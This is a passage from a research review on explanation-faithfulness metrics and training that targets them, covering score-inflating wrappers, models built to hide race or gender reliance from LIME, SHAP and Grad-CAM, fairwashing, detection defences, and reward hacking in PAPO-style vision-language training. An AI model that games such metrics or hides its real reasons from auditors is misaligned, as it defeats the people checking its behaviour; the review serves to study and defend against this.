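One of the two reasons Yoshikawa and Iwata give for trusting the gains is that their regularisers resemble random-mask training, so ID-ExpO should reduce missingness bias. The competing models still have that bias, which could inflate their scores, yet ID-ExpO beat them. This argument works for the insertion term, but the deletion term does the opposite of random-mask training. If the mask hides a horse's head and leaves its legs, random-mask training rewards the answer "horse" and the deletion term penalises it. The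 two terms may therefore train the model to respond to masks in quite different ways.

### Sensitivity-n as a check against overfitting

Their other reason is a gain on sensitivity-n, a metric that ID-ExpO doesn't train on directly. It hides n random features many times and measures

correlation between Σ φ(i) over the hidden features and f(x) − f(x∖S)

where S is the hidden set. A high correlation means that the attribution predicts which masks will hurt most. Yoshikawa and Iwata hid four random superpixels at a time. ID-ExpO improved the result on both datasets, the two versions of ExpO did not, and they conclude that ID-ExpO doesn't overfit to insertion and deletion.

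The check does rule out some kinds of overfitting. Its masks are random, so the model can't infer the label from a mask's shape. Every trial also hides the same number of squares, so a general tendency for grey areas to reduce the model's output would affect all trials alike and wouldn't raise the correlation.

But sensitivity-n still depends on the model's output when part of the image is hidden, and the training changed that output. The deletion term rewards the model for losing confidence when filler covers the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. A model could learn to do this without changing how it uses whole images. Hiding four random squares would then lower its confidence most when they fell on highlighted regions, and sensitivity-n would rise.

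ExpO fails this test even though its adapted fidelity penalty, the squared error of LIME's predictions on masked images, is close to what sensitivity-n measures. This may be because a model can reduce squared error by reacting less to masks, which does not improve the correlation. ID-ExpO makes the reactions larger, which may make them stand out from the noise, so part of its gain could come from this rather than from more accurate attribution.

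Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a range of such metrics can be written in a single form. Each compares the model's output on the original input with its output on altered ones, then combines the results, for instance by an average or a correlation. The metrics can still rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a gain on sensitivity-n wasn't guaranteed. The gain is some evidence of a broader improvement, but it isn't independent of the training signal.

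### A measure independent of the training signal

An independent measure would have to use inputs that the model wasn't trained to treat specially, such as whole images. It would also need a known answer about what the model relies on, which planted features can provide. Fine-tuning may change what the model relies on, so researchers would have to establish that answer separately before and after training.

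Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, use a measure of this kind to test a related form of training, which rewards attributions for matching regions people marked. They put pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square whose colour usually indicated the class. At test time they assigned the shortcut at random, so a model that still relied on it would lose accuracy. Training on the attributions increased their overlap with the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy under random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6. Training on images that showed only the clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8.

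Scores on perturbation-based faithfulness metrics did not reliably improve when overlap or accuracy did. Dembinsky and colleagues did not train on insertion and deletion, so their results don't refute Yoshikawa and Iwata. The results do show that a model's attributions can improve a lot by one standard while its behaviour on whole images barely changes.

### Saliency-guided training and REGEX

Two other methods train on explanations without targeting insertion or deletion. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) replaces the features with the lowest gradients and penalises any change in the output. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, which makes a text classifier less sensitive to small input changes and trains its attention weights to match Integrated Gradients,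 partly on texts with low-scoring words masked.

| Method | What training rewards | What its developers measured | Measures that avoid masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO | A good linear fit under small random changes | The same fit, stability, a user study | All of them |
| Saliency-guided training | The same output without low-gradient features | Accuracy after removal, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, recovery of known features | Recovery of known features |
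| REGEX | Smooth outputs, and attention that matches Integrated Gradients | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, accuracy of a new classifier, agreement between training runs | Agreement between training runs |
| ID-ExpO | Better insertion and deletion scores | Insertion, deletion, sensitivity-n | None |

Ismail and colleagues report modest gains on the masking metrics. For gradient explanations of film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. On e-SNLI, sufficiency improved from 0.420 to 0.387. However, a random ranking scored 0.366 there, better than every method they tested, before or after training.

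Their tests on synthetic time series are more useful because they knew which features carried the signal and could check the ranking directly. Precision above the random baseline rose for all six explanation methods on a convolutional network (from 0.106 to 0.168 for gradient explanations), but fell for five of the six on a Transformer. A Transformer may not use every informative feature, so a lower score doesn't prove that its explanations got worse. Even so, the test doesn't support the claim for Transformers, where it would now matter most because today's language models use them.

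REGEX raised sufficiency scores much further, but on some datasets the scores of random explanations rose almost as much. The table uses Li and colleagues' version of sufficiency, which is rescaled so that higher is better. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

| Ranking | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, REGEX | Instrument reviews, ordinary | Instrument reviews, REGEX |
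|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| DeepLift | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

On the instrument reviews, the score for Integrated Gradients rose by 0.41 and the score for random words rose by 0.36, so most of the gain did not come from choosing the right words. Random explanations also improved in Hsia and colleagues' experiments on inflating scores. But DeepLift's lead over random words grew on both datasets, which is better evidence for REGEX than the raw scores.

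Most of REGEX's gain seems to come from making the model less sensitive to small changes. On short film reviews, DeepLift's sufficiency was 0.71 with the full method, 0.64 without training on explanations, and 0.42 without robustness training. This fits the view that smoother models are easier to explain, though robustness training may also change how a model reacts to missing words.

Li and colleagues also trained new classifiers on only the words that REGEX's explanations selected. On Yelp reviews, using DeepLift to choose the words, the new classifier's F1 score was 97.1 when the words came from a REGEX model and 93.6 when they came from an ordinary model. Like the keeping version of ROAR, this shows that the words are informative, but not that the original model relied on them. The agreement test uses no masks and compares explanations between models trained from different starting points.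 The top quarter of words overlapped by about 0.49 on average, up from 0.36. This greater consistency is useful, but the explanations could still be wrong in the same way across models.

### Later use and criticism

No other group seems to have published a replication of ID-ExpO. The closest later test is *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024), which trains language models and their attention-based explanations directly on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other criteria. Training for comprehensiveness gave the ELECTRA model a comprehensiveness score of 0.427 on SNLI, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients, but reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.5%. Models trained on several criteria at once did worse on each than models trained on that criterion alone. Xie and colleagues found that the criteria conflicted, whereas training on one might be expected to help the others if all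 the scores measured one underlying quality.

Researchers still accept better faithfulness scores after training as evidence of better explanations. *TriGuard* (2025) adds a penalty on the entropy of attributions and treats steeper deletion and insertion curves as "confirming improved saliency faithfulness". *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model with a reward for saliency maps that match marked regions, then tests it further by adding noise to the foreground or the background. The trained model loses more accuracy than the original from foreground noise and less from background noise. The noise is artificial, but it differs from the saliency reward, and the opposite effects are hard to explain by greater sensitivity to damaged images in general.

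Researchers have also applied this approach to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations that are likely to pass faithfulness tests, which it calls "pseudo-faithful", because no set of truly faithful explanations is available. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that if developers optimise faithfulness metrics together with human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

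## The view that optimising a masking score destroys its meaning

Hsia and colleagues argue that masking scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. They pushed scores close to their maximum while leaving the explanations almost unchanged. This casts doubt on Yoshikawa and Iwata's view that a better score after training is a sign of a more faithful explanation.

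Hsia and colleagues argue against dismissing this as cheating, because benchmarks are meant to be optimised, and optimising a good one produces something useful. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required advances in computer vision. If people can maximise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving any explanation, these scores can't guide research in the same way.

### A wrapper that recognises masked text

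In 2023 Hsia and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on five of the ERASER datasets and wrapped each classifier in a second BERT model and a simple rule. The second model classifies a text as whole, missing the words that an explanation picked out, or containing only those words. Whole texts go to the original classifier. If the explanation's words are missing, the rule sets the confidence in the predicted label to 0, and if only those words are left, it sets the confidence to 1.

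Each explanation names the 10% of words with the highest scores. These are the results for film reviews, with sufficiency converted so that lower is better:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
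| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. Comprehensiveness had far more room to improve than sufficiency, because the ordinary classifier was still 77.7% confident on average with the explanation's words removed and already 85.8% confident with only those words visible. The wrapper cut the first figure to 1.6%. On BoolQ, where sufficiency had more room to improve, it improved by 0.20 on average and comprehensiveness rose by 0.63.

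Random explanations are the most worrying case, because their words are chosen without using the classifier. On film reviews, they scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 on the ordinary classifier. But the film-review scores for random explanations probably contain an error. They are identical to those for random words on BoolQ, and they don't fit the average confidences that Hsia and colleagues report for film reviews, which imply a comprehensiveness of about 0.05 and a sufficiency of about 0.35 on the ordinary classifier. The conclusion doesn't depend on these scores, because the wrapper also raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations on FEVER, from 0.04 to 0.91, while LIME scored 0.09 on the ordinary classifier. The F1 score on FEVER fell only from 90.7 to 90.0.

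The new scores accurately describe how the wrapped system responds to masking, since it does lose confidence when the explanation's words are removed. But when it reads a whole review, its answer comes from the same classifier as before, so the rise of 0.71 for attention can't reflect any change in how the system uses real reviews. The wrapped system and the original classifier are an example of two models that agree on real inputs but differ on masked ones.

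Hsia and colleagues say that the explanations also stay the same most of the time, because the wrapper recognises 99% of whole texts. This is enough for attention and gradients, which are computed from the whole text alone. LIME runs the model on masked texts, so its explanations would stay the same only if the wrapper didn't interfere with those runs.

### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the label

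Another way to grade an explanation is to test whether a separate model can predict the label from the features it selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a test, EVAL-X, to catch a fault in methods that train two networks together. In these methods, a selector picks a few features from the input, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. On images of handwritten digits, one such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose.

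EVAL-X replaces the predictor with an evaluator trained separately from the selector. The evaluator learns to predict the correct label from randomly masked inputs in which each feature is visible half the time, so it cannot learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's pixels was 11.4%, about chance. For INVASE, whose masks also depend on the input, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% under EVAL-X.

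Jethani and colleagues also built their own selector, REAL-X, whose predictor, like the evaluator, trains on random masks. Its accuracy fell much less, from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists who compared four methods' selections on chest X-rays gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08.

Hsia and colleagues then made explanations that contain almost no information about the model and still pass the test. They took the predicted label for a film review and chose the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without looking at how the model reached its prediction. Given ten such words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the model on whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of 10% or more as a sign that an explanation encodes the label, so the test did not flag these explanations.

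The trick only narrowly went undetected. The result varied by ±5.4 points across five evaluators, so some of them would probably have caught the trick. Accuracy was only 77.6% with five words but reached 91.7% with 50.

These explanations do contain information about the label. If a review contains "wonderful" and "superb", those words are good evidence that it is positive, and the evaluator is right to predict that it is. But the model may have based its prediction on other words, and EVAL-X can't detect this because it never runs the model.

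The EVAL-X experiment doesn't show that anyone could inflate the scores of a model trained on random masks by altering its outputs. The evaluator trains on the same kind of data as Hase and colleagues' models, but the evaluator and the model are different networks. In the experiment, the explanation changes while the evaluator's response to masks stays the same, whereas the wrapper changes the system's response to masks and leaves the explanation alone.

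Sensible outputs on masked inputs aren't enough to make a good score trustworthy. A sentiment model trained on random masks would probably be confident when it saw only ten typical words. An explanation consisting of those words would then get a good sufficiency score, even if the model relies on other words when it sees the whole review.

EVAL-X may also be too harsh on short explanations. The digit images have 784 pixels, and if each is visible half the time, nearly every training image shows between 350 and 434 of them. The evaluator practically never sees an image with one visible pixel. *Hide&Seek* (2026) suggests that REAL-X's predictor, which trains on the same kind of masks, performs poorly on synthetic data for this reason. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and got similar results.

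Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This guarantee doesn't hold for lower scores, and an explanation that has to be short will often score below the maximum.

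In one test by Puli and colleagues, each image contains a colour and two animal pictures, and the colour determines which picture decides the label. An explanation that shows only the deciding picture hides the role of the colour. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better for both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, the alternative they propose.

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
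|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding picture | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Only the deciding picture | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The same picture every time | −0.61 | −0.61 |

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for the information contained in the choice of features, so the explanation that hides the colour drops to last place. This order isn't obviously better, because someone who wants to understand a prediction might learn more from the deciding picture than from a fixed one that is often irrelevant. Still, STRIPE-X is better than EVAL-X at exposing what an explanation leaves out. ROAR did worse than both and gave the same score to the explanation that hides the colour as to the complete one.

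Puli and colleagues add that such a test can explain a model instead of the data if the labels are the model's predictions. The evaluator would then depend on the model, but it would still learn only which features predict the model's output, and the model may use different ones.

### Models built to mislead explanation methods

The wrapper inflates the grade of an explanation, but other researchers have built models whose explanations are themselves false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started from classifiers that decided by race or gender alone and produced versions that hid this from LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model on altered records, which often look unlike real ones, so a model can treat them differently from real records.

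The datasets cover defendants' risk of reoffending (COMPAS), violent crime in US communities, and credit applications in Germany. The last column gives the share of real records on which the version aimed at SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased classifier.

| Dataset | What the model used | LIME ranked another feature first | SHAP ranked another feature first | Decisions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
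| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and a feature unrelated to race received 0.42. The classifiers designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real records as the openly biased ones, but hiding the bias from SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of decisions. The deception also worked less well against SHAP when it used two unrelated features instead of one, and race still ranked first in roughly 30% of cases.

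In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted the edge of the picture instead of the object. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, this worked for 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. They also tried to swap the heat maps for the two classes in pictures that combined an elephant and a fire engine, which succeeded about 95% of the time on the VGG19 network but almost never on DenseNet121.

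They then checked whether the fine-tuning had changed what a network used or only what its map showed. They took a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps no longer highlighted the most important regions and removed pixels step by step, as in the deletion metric. Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's map lowered the altered network's output almost exactly as it had lowered the original's. Using the new map's order lowered the output less than random removal did. The altered network was apparently still using the old regions.

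Here a masking check exposed a false explanation because the fine-tuning had targeted Grad-CAM, which depends on gradients, and had left the network's response to masks largely unchanged. If the training had also rewarded a good deletion score, the same check would have been much weaker evidence.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such manipulation is possible. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features, and training determines a classifier's behaviour only along those directions. Gradients depend mostly on the remaining ones. They prove that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the data and a gradient map close to any chosen target. If the data have D features but vary in only d directions, the mean squared error between the map and the target is at most

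d / D

with the importance scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For images of 1,000 pixels that vary in 20 directions, the error is at most 0.02. This resembles Frye and colleagues' result about families of functions that agree on the data.

Anders and colleagues made the heat maps of image classifiers show the number 42 whatever the picture contained. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The researchers also give a simple lending example in which the classifier relies mainly on gender while its explanation points to income and tax.

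Only some of this work bears directly on occlusion. Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues manipulated explanations that use gradients or similar signals from inside the network. Slack and colleagues deceived a version of LIME that adds random noise to a record rather than hiding features. Their SHAP results are the closest to occlusion, because SHAP replaces features with values from other records. The deception was less complete with SHAP than with LIME.

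### Detection and defence

A model can fool LIME and SHAP only if it can distinguish altered records from real ones. Slack and colleagues tested this by varying how well their models recognised altered records. LIME was not fooled until recognition reached an F1 score of about 0.8, when it failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.45.

Several defences therefore make the altered records more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes two methods that weaken the deception. One is a variant of SHAP that draws its replacement values from similar records, and the other, EMaP, alters records in ways that better preserve the structure of the data.

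Carmichael and Scheirer look for inconsistent decisions. The auditor collects real records and compares the model's decision on each query with the labels of the most similar real records. The method flags the model if its decisions disagree with those labels much more on altered records than on real ones. In tests on real datasets, the method detected the concealment and restored the hidden features to the explanations. It needs only the model's decisions, not its confidence.

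A model with no hidden purpose might trigger the same alarm if it handled unfamiliar inputs badly. An auditor may find this acceptable, since LIME and SHAP would be unreliable on that model too.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score remained effective until recognition reached an F1 score of about 0.75, then gradually became less effective. But each model in this test was built to deceive either LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test needs a model built to deceive the combination. Multiplication also loses information about direction, because two negative scores give a positive product.

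For gradient explanations, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the data, which training does determine. The explanations of an original and a manipulated network then look much alike. The defence also worked fairly well against a network they trained specifically to defeat it. Its main drawback is the computation needed to estimate which directions the data follow. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and would be much harder for ImageNet. Heo and colleagues found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image also helps. Manipulating the averaged maps reduced top-5 accuracy by around 10%, compared with about 1% for ordinary maps.

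These defences target false explanations rather than inflated grades, but the comparison with similar records might still expose Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. A long positive review with a tenth of its words missing usually still resembles other positive reviews, yet the wrapper assigns no confidence to the label "positive".

### From deliberate manipulation to ordinary training

In all of these manipulations, researchers set out to produce a misleading result. Their success proves that a high score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about how often misleading results will arise when training only rewards the score. Hsia and colleagues wrote the wrapper's rule by hand, and Slack and colleagues designed their models' double behaviour. Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues used gradient descent, but their loss functions explicitly rewarded the false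 maps.

There is still reason to expect that training on a masking score will inflate it somewhat, because the ordinary classification loss does not directly penalise inflation and masks are easy for the model to recognise.

Training can produce a shortcut of this sort unintentionally, as it did with L2X. The loss rewarded accurate predictions from few pixels, and encoding digits in pixel positions was an easy way to achieve them. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent this, but when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch per image, it selected the explanation that hides the colour for the whole dataset. The reward used in contrast training can also make a model collapse.

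But L2X was less constrained than most models in score-targeted training. Its selector could choose any pixel, and its predictor trained on those choices, so training could produce a code between the two. In ID-ExpO, LIME or Grad-CAM computes the explanation by a fixed formula, so the model can influence it only through its outputs or gradients, which makes a code harder to establish.

The side effects of training on the score also suggest that models don't simply learn the wrapper's trick. The trick can bring comprehensiveness close to its limit with almost no loss of accuracy, but when Xie and colleagues trained ELECTRA for comprehensiveness, the score stayed well below its limit and accuracy fell. These results fit a model that has come to rely on fewer words better than one that has learned to respond to masks. The evidence is weak, because accuracy might also fall if one network has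 to learn two different behaviours.

Partial inflation of the score therefore seems likely when a loss rewards ever lower confidence on masked inputs, as ID-ExpO's deletion term does. Nearly complete inflation, with no change in how the model uses whole inputs, is less likely to arise by accident. Readers can't tell either kind of inflation from a real improvement by looking at the score alone.

### Recognisable masks

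Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the wrapper can recognise masked inputs, which may not be possible for explanation methods whose masked inputs look like ordinary ones. This condition can still hold after random-mask training, because mask tokens are just as visible to a model that has often seen them. A model trained this way even needs to detect which features are missing, because the best prediction depends on that.

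Random-mask training penalises wrong outputs on masked inputs. If 70% of the reviews with the same visible words are positive, as in the earlier example, an output of 0.01 for "positive" has an average loss of 3.23, about five times the lowest possible. A model that lost its confidence on every masked review, as the wrapped system does, would have a very high training loss.

The penalty is much smaller if the model loses its confidence only on the masks that an explanation would produce. Take a review of 20 words and an explanation that names two of them. There are 190 ways to hide two words. If random-mask training hides a random pair each time, it hides the explanation's pair once in 190 times on average, whereas a deletion term that hides the top two words does so every time. Let f be the output for the correct label on that one masked review. With a weight of 0.1 on the deletion term,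 the highest that Yoshikawa and Iwata use, the average contributions to the loss are

random-mask training = −(1/190) · log f

deletion term = 0.1 · log f

The two terms push f in opposite directions, but the deletion term is 19 times as strong. Their sum keeps falling as f approaches zero. Adding random masks to score-targeted training therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the incentive to inflate the score.

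This calculation treats each masked review as if the model learned it separately, but training on the other 189 pairs would also move the output towards a sensible value. To avoid this, the model would have to distinguish the explanation's masks from random ones, which is harder than detecting a gap. Hsia and colleagues didn't test a wrapper on a model trained with random masks. Madsen and colleagues found that a model treated explanation masks as normal after masked fine-tuning, so it apparently had no special response to them. That could change if the model were then trained on a masking score.

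Replacing hidden words or pixels with realistic content would leave no visible gap, making masked inputs much harder to detect. But the generated content may restore the evidence that the check was supposed to remove, as in Picard and colleagues' husky example.

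## Rewarding vision-language models for depending on the unmasked image

Developers now use contrast training mainly on vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The usual training rewards a response if its final answer is correct, however the model reached it. This does little to train the model to use the image, because the text of a question often repeats much of what the image shows. If a geometry question states the lengths of the sides, a model may be able to answer without using the diagram, and it gets the same reward as one that used it.

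Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained this way and traced 67% to misreading the image, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. In many of these cases the logic and algebra were sound. They concluded that training should also reward the model for using the image, and chose to measure that use by masking it.

### How PAPO works

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO, 2025) builds on a standard algorithm called GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to each question and gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) more likely in responses with positive results and less likely in those with negative ones.

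PAPO adds a comparison with a masked image:

1. The model writes its responses with the whole image in view.
2. PAPO copies the image and blacks out each small square patch with a probability of 60%.
3. The model processes the same responses again with the masked copy, without writing anything new. This gives the probability of each token when most of the image is missing.
4. Training adjusts the model to increase the KL divergence between its outputs in the two cases, alongside the reward for correct answers.

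Let π be the model's output with the whole image and π_mask its output with the masked one. Training maximises

GRPO objective + γ · KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ · H(π) − η₂ · H(π_mask)

The weight γ is usually 0.01 or 0.02. H is entropy, which measures how widely an output spreads over different possibilities. The two entropy penalties are optional.

Calculating the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so the paper estimates it by averaging r − log r − 1 over the sampled responses. It gives r as a response's probability with the whole image divided by its probability with the masked one. But for responses sampled with the whole image, this estimator needs the inverse ratio. The table compares the two versions on the earlier two-answer question, where the right answer has a probability of 0.90 with the whole image and 0.50 with the masked one.

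| Sampled answer | Share of samples | Masked ÷ whole | Estimate | Whole ÷ masked, as printed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 5.00 | 2.39 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | | 0.27 |

The inverse ratio gives the correct divergence of 0.37, and the printed one gives 0.27. The error may be only in the paper, but if it is also in the code, it would affect training. If the right answer's probability on the masked image fell to 0.01, the KL divergence would be 3.8 and the printed version would be about 76, so training would push that probability down far more strongly.

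The printed entropy formula also lacks its minus sign. *Q-Hawkeye* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss to train a model that rates image quality, and prints both formulas in the standard form.

### The size of the gains

Wang and colleagues report that PAPO raised average accuracy by between 4.4% and 17.5% on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, geometry and logic, and by up to 19.1% on the benchmarks that depend most on the image. These gains are relative and vary a lot with the baseline. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reference penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO without this penalty.

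| Model and training | Without the contrast term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| 3B, GRPO with no reference penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| 7B, GRPO with no reference penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| 7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27 | 63.16 |

The 17.5% gain comes from the fifth row, where the baseline collapsed during training. An entropy penalty delayed that collapse and reduced PAPO's lead to 0.89 points. On the 7B model with GRPO, removing the reference penalty improved accuracy almost as much as adding the contrast term. The gains on the 3B model are more robust.

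Much of the improvement on the 7B model with GRPO also came from a single object-counting benchmark. Accuracy there rose from 73.94% to 89.81%, accounting for about three-fifths of the gain in the average. Counting objects in a scene requires seeing them, so PAPO's developers would hope for this result, but the gains on the other benchmarks were modest.

In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, another group (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the methods and found gains of about the same size. PAPO scored 53.58% and DAPO 52.69% on the 7B model, while PAPO scored 45.19% and DAPO 43.84% on the 3B model. They took DAPO's results from before it collapsed.

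Wang and colleagues also report 30.5% fewer perception errors, based on sorting wrong answers by hand. On 60 questions where the GRPO model had misread the image, 41% of the PAPO model's answers were correct, 24% still contained perception errors and 25% contained other errors. Some answers might have changed anyway, because the models choose their words partly at random. Running the GRPO model again on the same questions would have shown how many.

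### What happens when the contrast term is too strong

With γ at 0.04, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.38%, compared with 47.92% without the contrast term. The 7B model was more sensitive and collapsed at 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues regularised it. They warn about this "hacking", in which the model over-optimises the term.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, saw DAPO training collapse into gibberish without a contrast term. But in Wang and colleagues' GRPO experiments, raising γ was enough to cause a collapse, so the contrast term was probably responsible there.

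The collapsed 7B model often began a response sensibly, then drifted into irrelevant text, numbers and meaningless strings. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely responses related to their questions, and the collapsed model's average rating was about 18% lower than that of a model trained with GRPO. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to exploit the contrast term by producing unpredictable tokens.

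The estimator may have made this easier. Most tokens contribute almost nothing to the divergence because the model can predict them from the preceding text. But if a token has a probability of 0.5 with one version of the image and 0.01 with the other, its estimated contribution can be as high as 45. A few strange tokens can add more to the objective than a whole response based on a careful reading of the image.

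It is unclear whether the divergence rose or fell during the collapse. Wang and colleagues write that the contrast term dropped drastically, which is odd if the model was over-optimising it. But they also call the term a loss, which training normally minimises, so the figure that dropped may have been the negative of the divergence. In that case the divergence rose sharply, and an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the broken model depended heavily on the image.

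Average accuracy doesn't always reveal a collapse either. Wang and colleagues say that one 7B run with weak entropy penalties collapsed late in training, but they report an average of 59.35% for it, slightly above GRPO's 58.78%. Its counting score of 92.50% was higher than that of the runs with stronger penalties.

Blacking out the whole image made the collapse come sooner. It also brought little benefit when training stayed stable. The 3B model averaged 48.51%, compared with 48.87% when 80% of the patches were black. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fully black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of what it shows. Partial masks make this harder, since the model has to respond to the missing content, not just to the presence of a picture. But black squares are still easy to recognise, so partial masks don't rule out a learned reaction to the mask itself.

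### How the entropy penalties work

Output entropy rose for both the whole and the masked image as training collapsed, so Wang and colleagues tried penalising it. They compared four remedies on the 7B model. Three prevented the collapse: a stronger reference penalty (60.42% average accuracy), an entropy penalty on the whole-image output (61.12%), and entropy penalties on both outputs (61.66%). Penalising only the masked output's entropy just delayed the collapse. Using both entropy penalties also failed when γ was 0.04, or when γ was 0.02 and there was no reference penalty.

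PAPO computes its entropy penalty on the masked output from responses that the model generated with the whole image. Xie and colleagues point out that in their version this gives a cross-entropy. The penalty gets smaller when the model assigns those responses a higher probability given the masked image. In principle, a penalty on the entropy itself would instead make the model more confident when most of the image is hidden, which is undesirable.

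The masked penalty works against the contrast term, which rewards the model for finding its answers less likely when patches are missing. In the 7B run with GRPO, the penalty's weight is 0.05 and the contrast term's is 0.02. If the code uses the standard formulas, the penalty always outweighs the contrast term's effect on the masked output. Training then does little to directly lower the right answer's probability when patches are missing, and the model can increase the contrast mainly by becoming more confident with the whole image.

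The 3B run with GRPO had no entropy penalties, so the full incentive to distort the masked output remained. An auditor would therefore need to know the weight of every term, not just whether a developer used PAPO.

### Using the contrast to choose tokens

Several later methods still compare two versions of the image, but they use the comparison to decide which parts of a response the model should learn from, instead of training it to increase the difference. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, although only some tokens depend on the image.

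Huang and colleagues' method, VPPO (October 2025), blacks out each patch with 50% probability and calculates the divergence for every token. It then trains the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence. It also gives somewhat more weight to responses with a high average divergence, whether they are right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested this selection by comparing several ways of choosing tokens for a 7B model. Average accuracy was 55.0% with all tokens, 54.8% with a random 40%, 55.7% with the 40% that the model was least certain about, and 57.1% with tokens chosen by divergence. The masked contrast therefore helps to find tokens worth learning from. The high-divergence tokens included numbers and geometric terms, but also words such as "Since" and "Therefore", so a high divergence doesn't necessarily mean that a token describes something in the image.

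PGPO (Ye et al., April 2026) takes a similar approach but removes the entire image instead of masking patches. It scales the divergences within each response to run from 0 to 1, then reduces the credit for tokens below 0.4 and increases it for those above. Finally, it rescales the credit to keep the total the same. For three tokens with scaled divergences of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the weights are about 0.18, 0.71 and 2.12, which still add up to 3.

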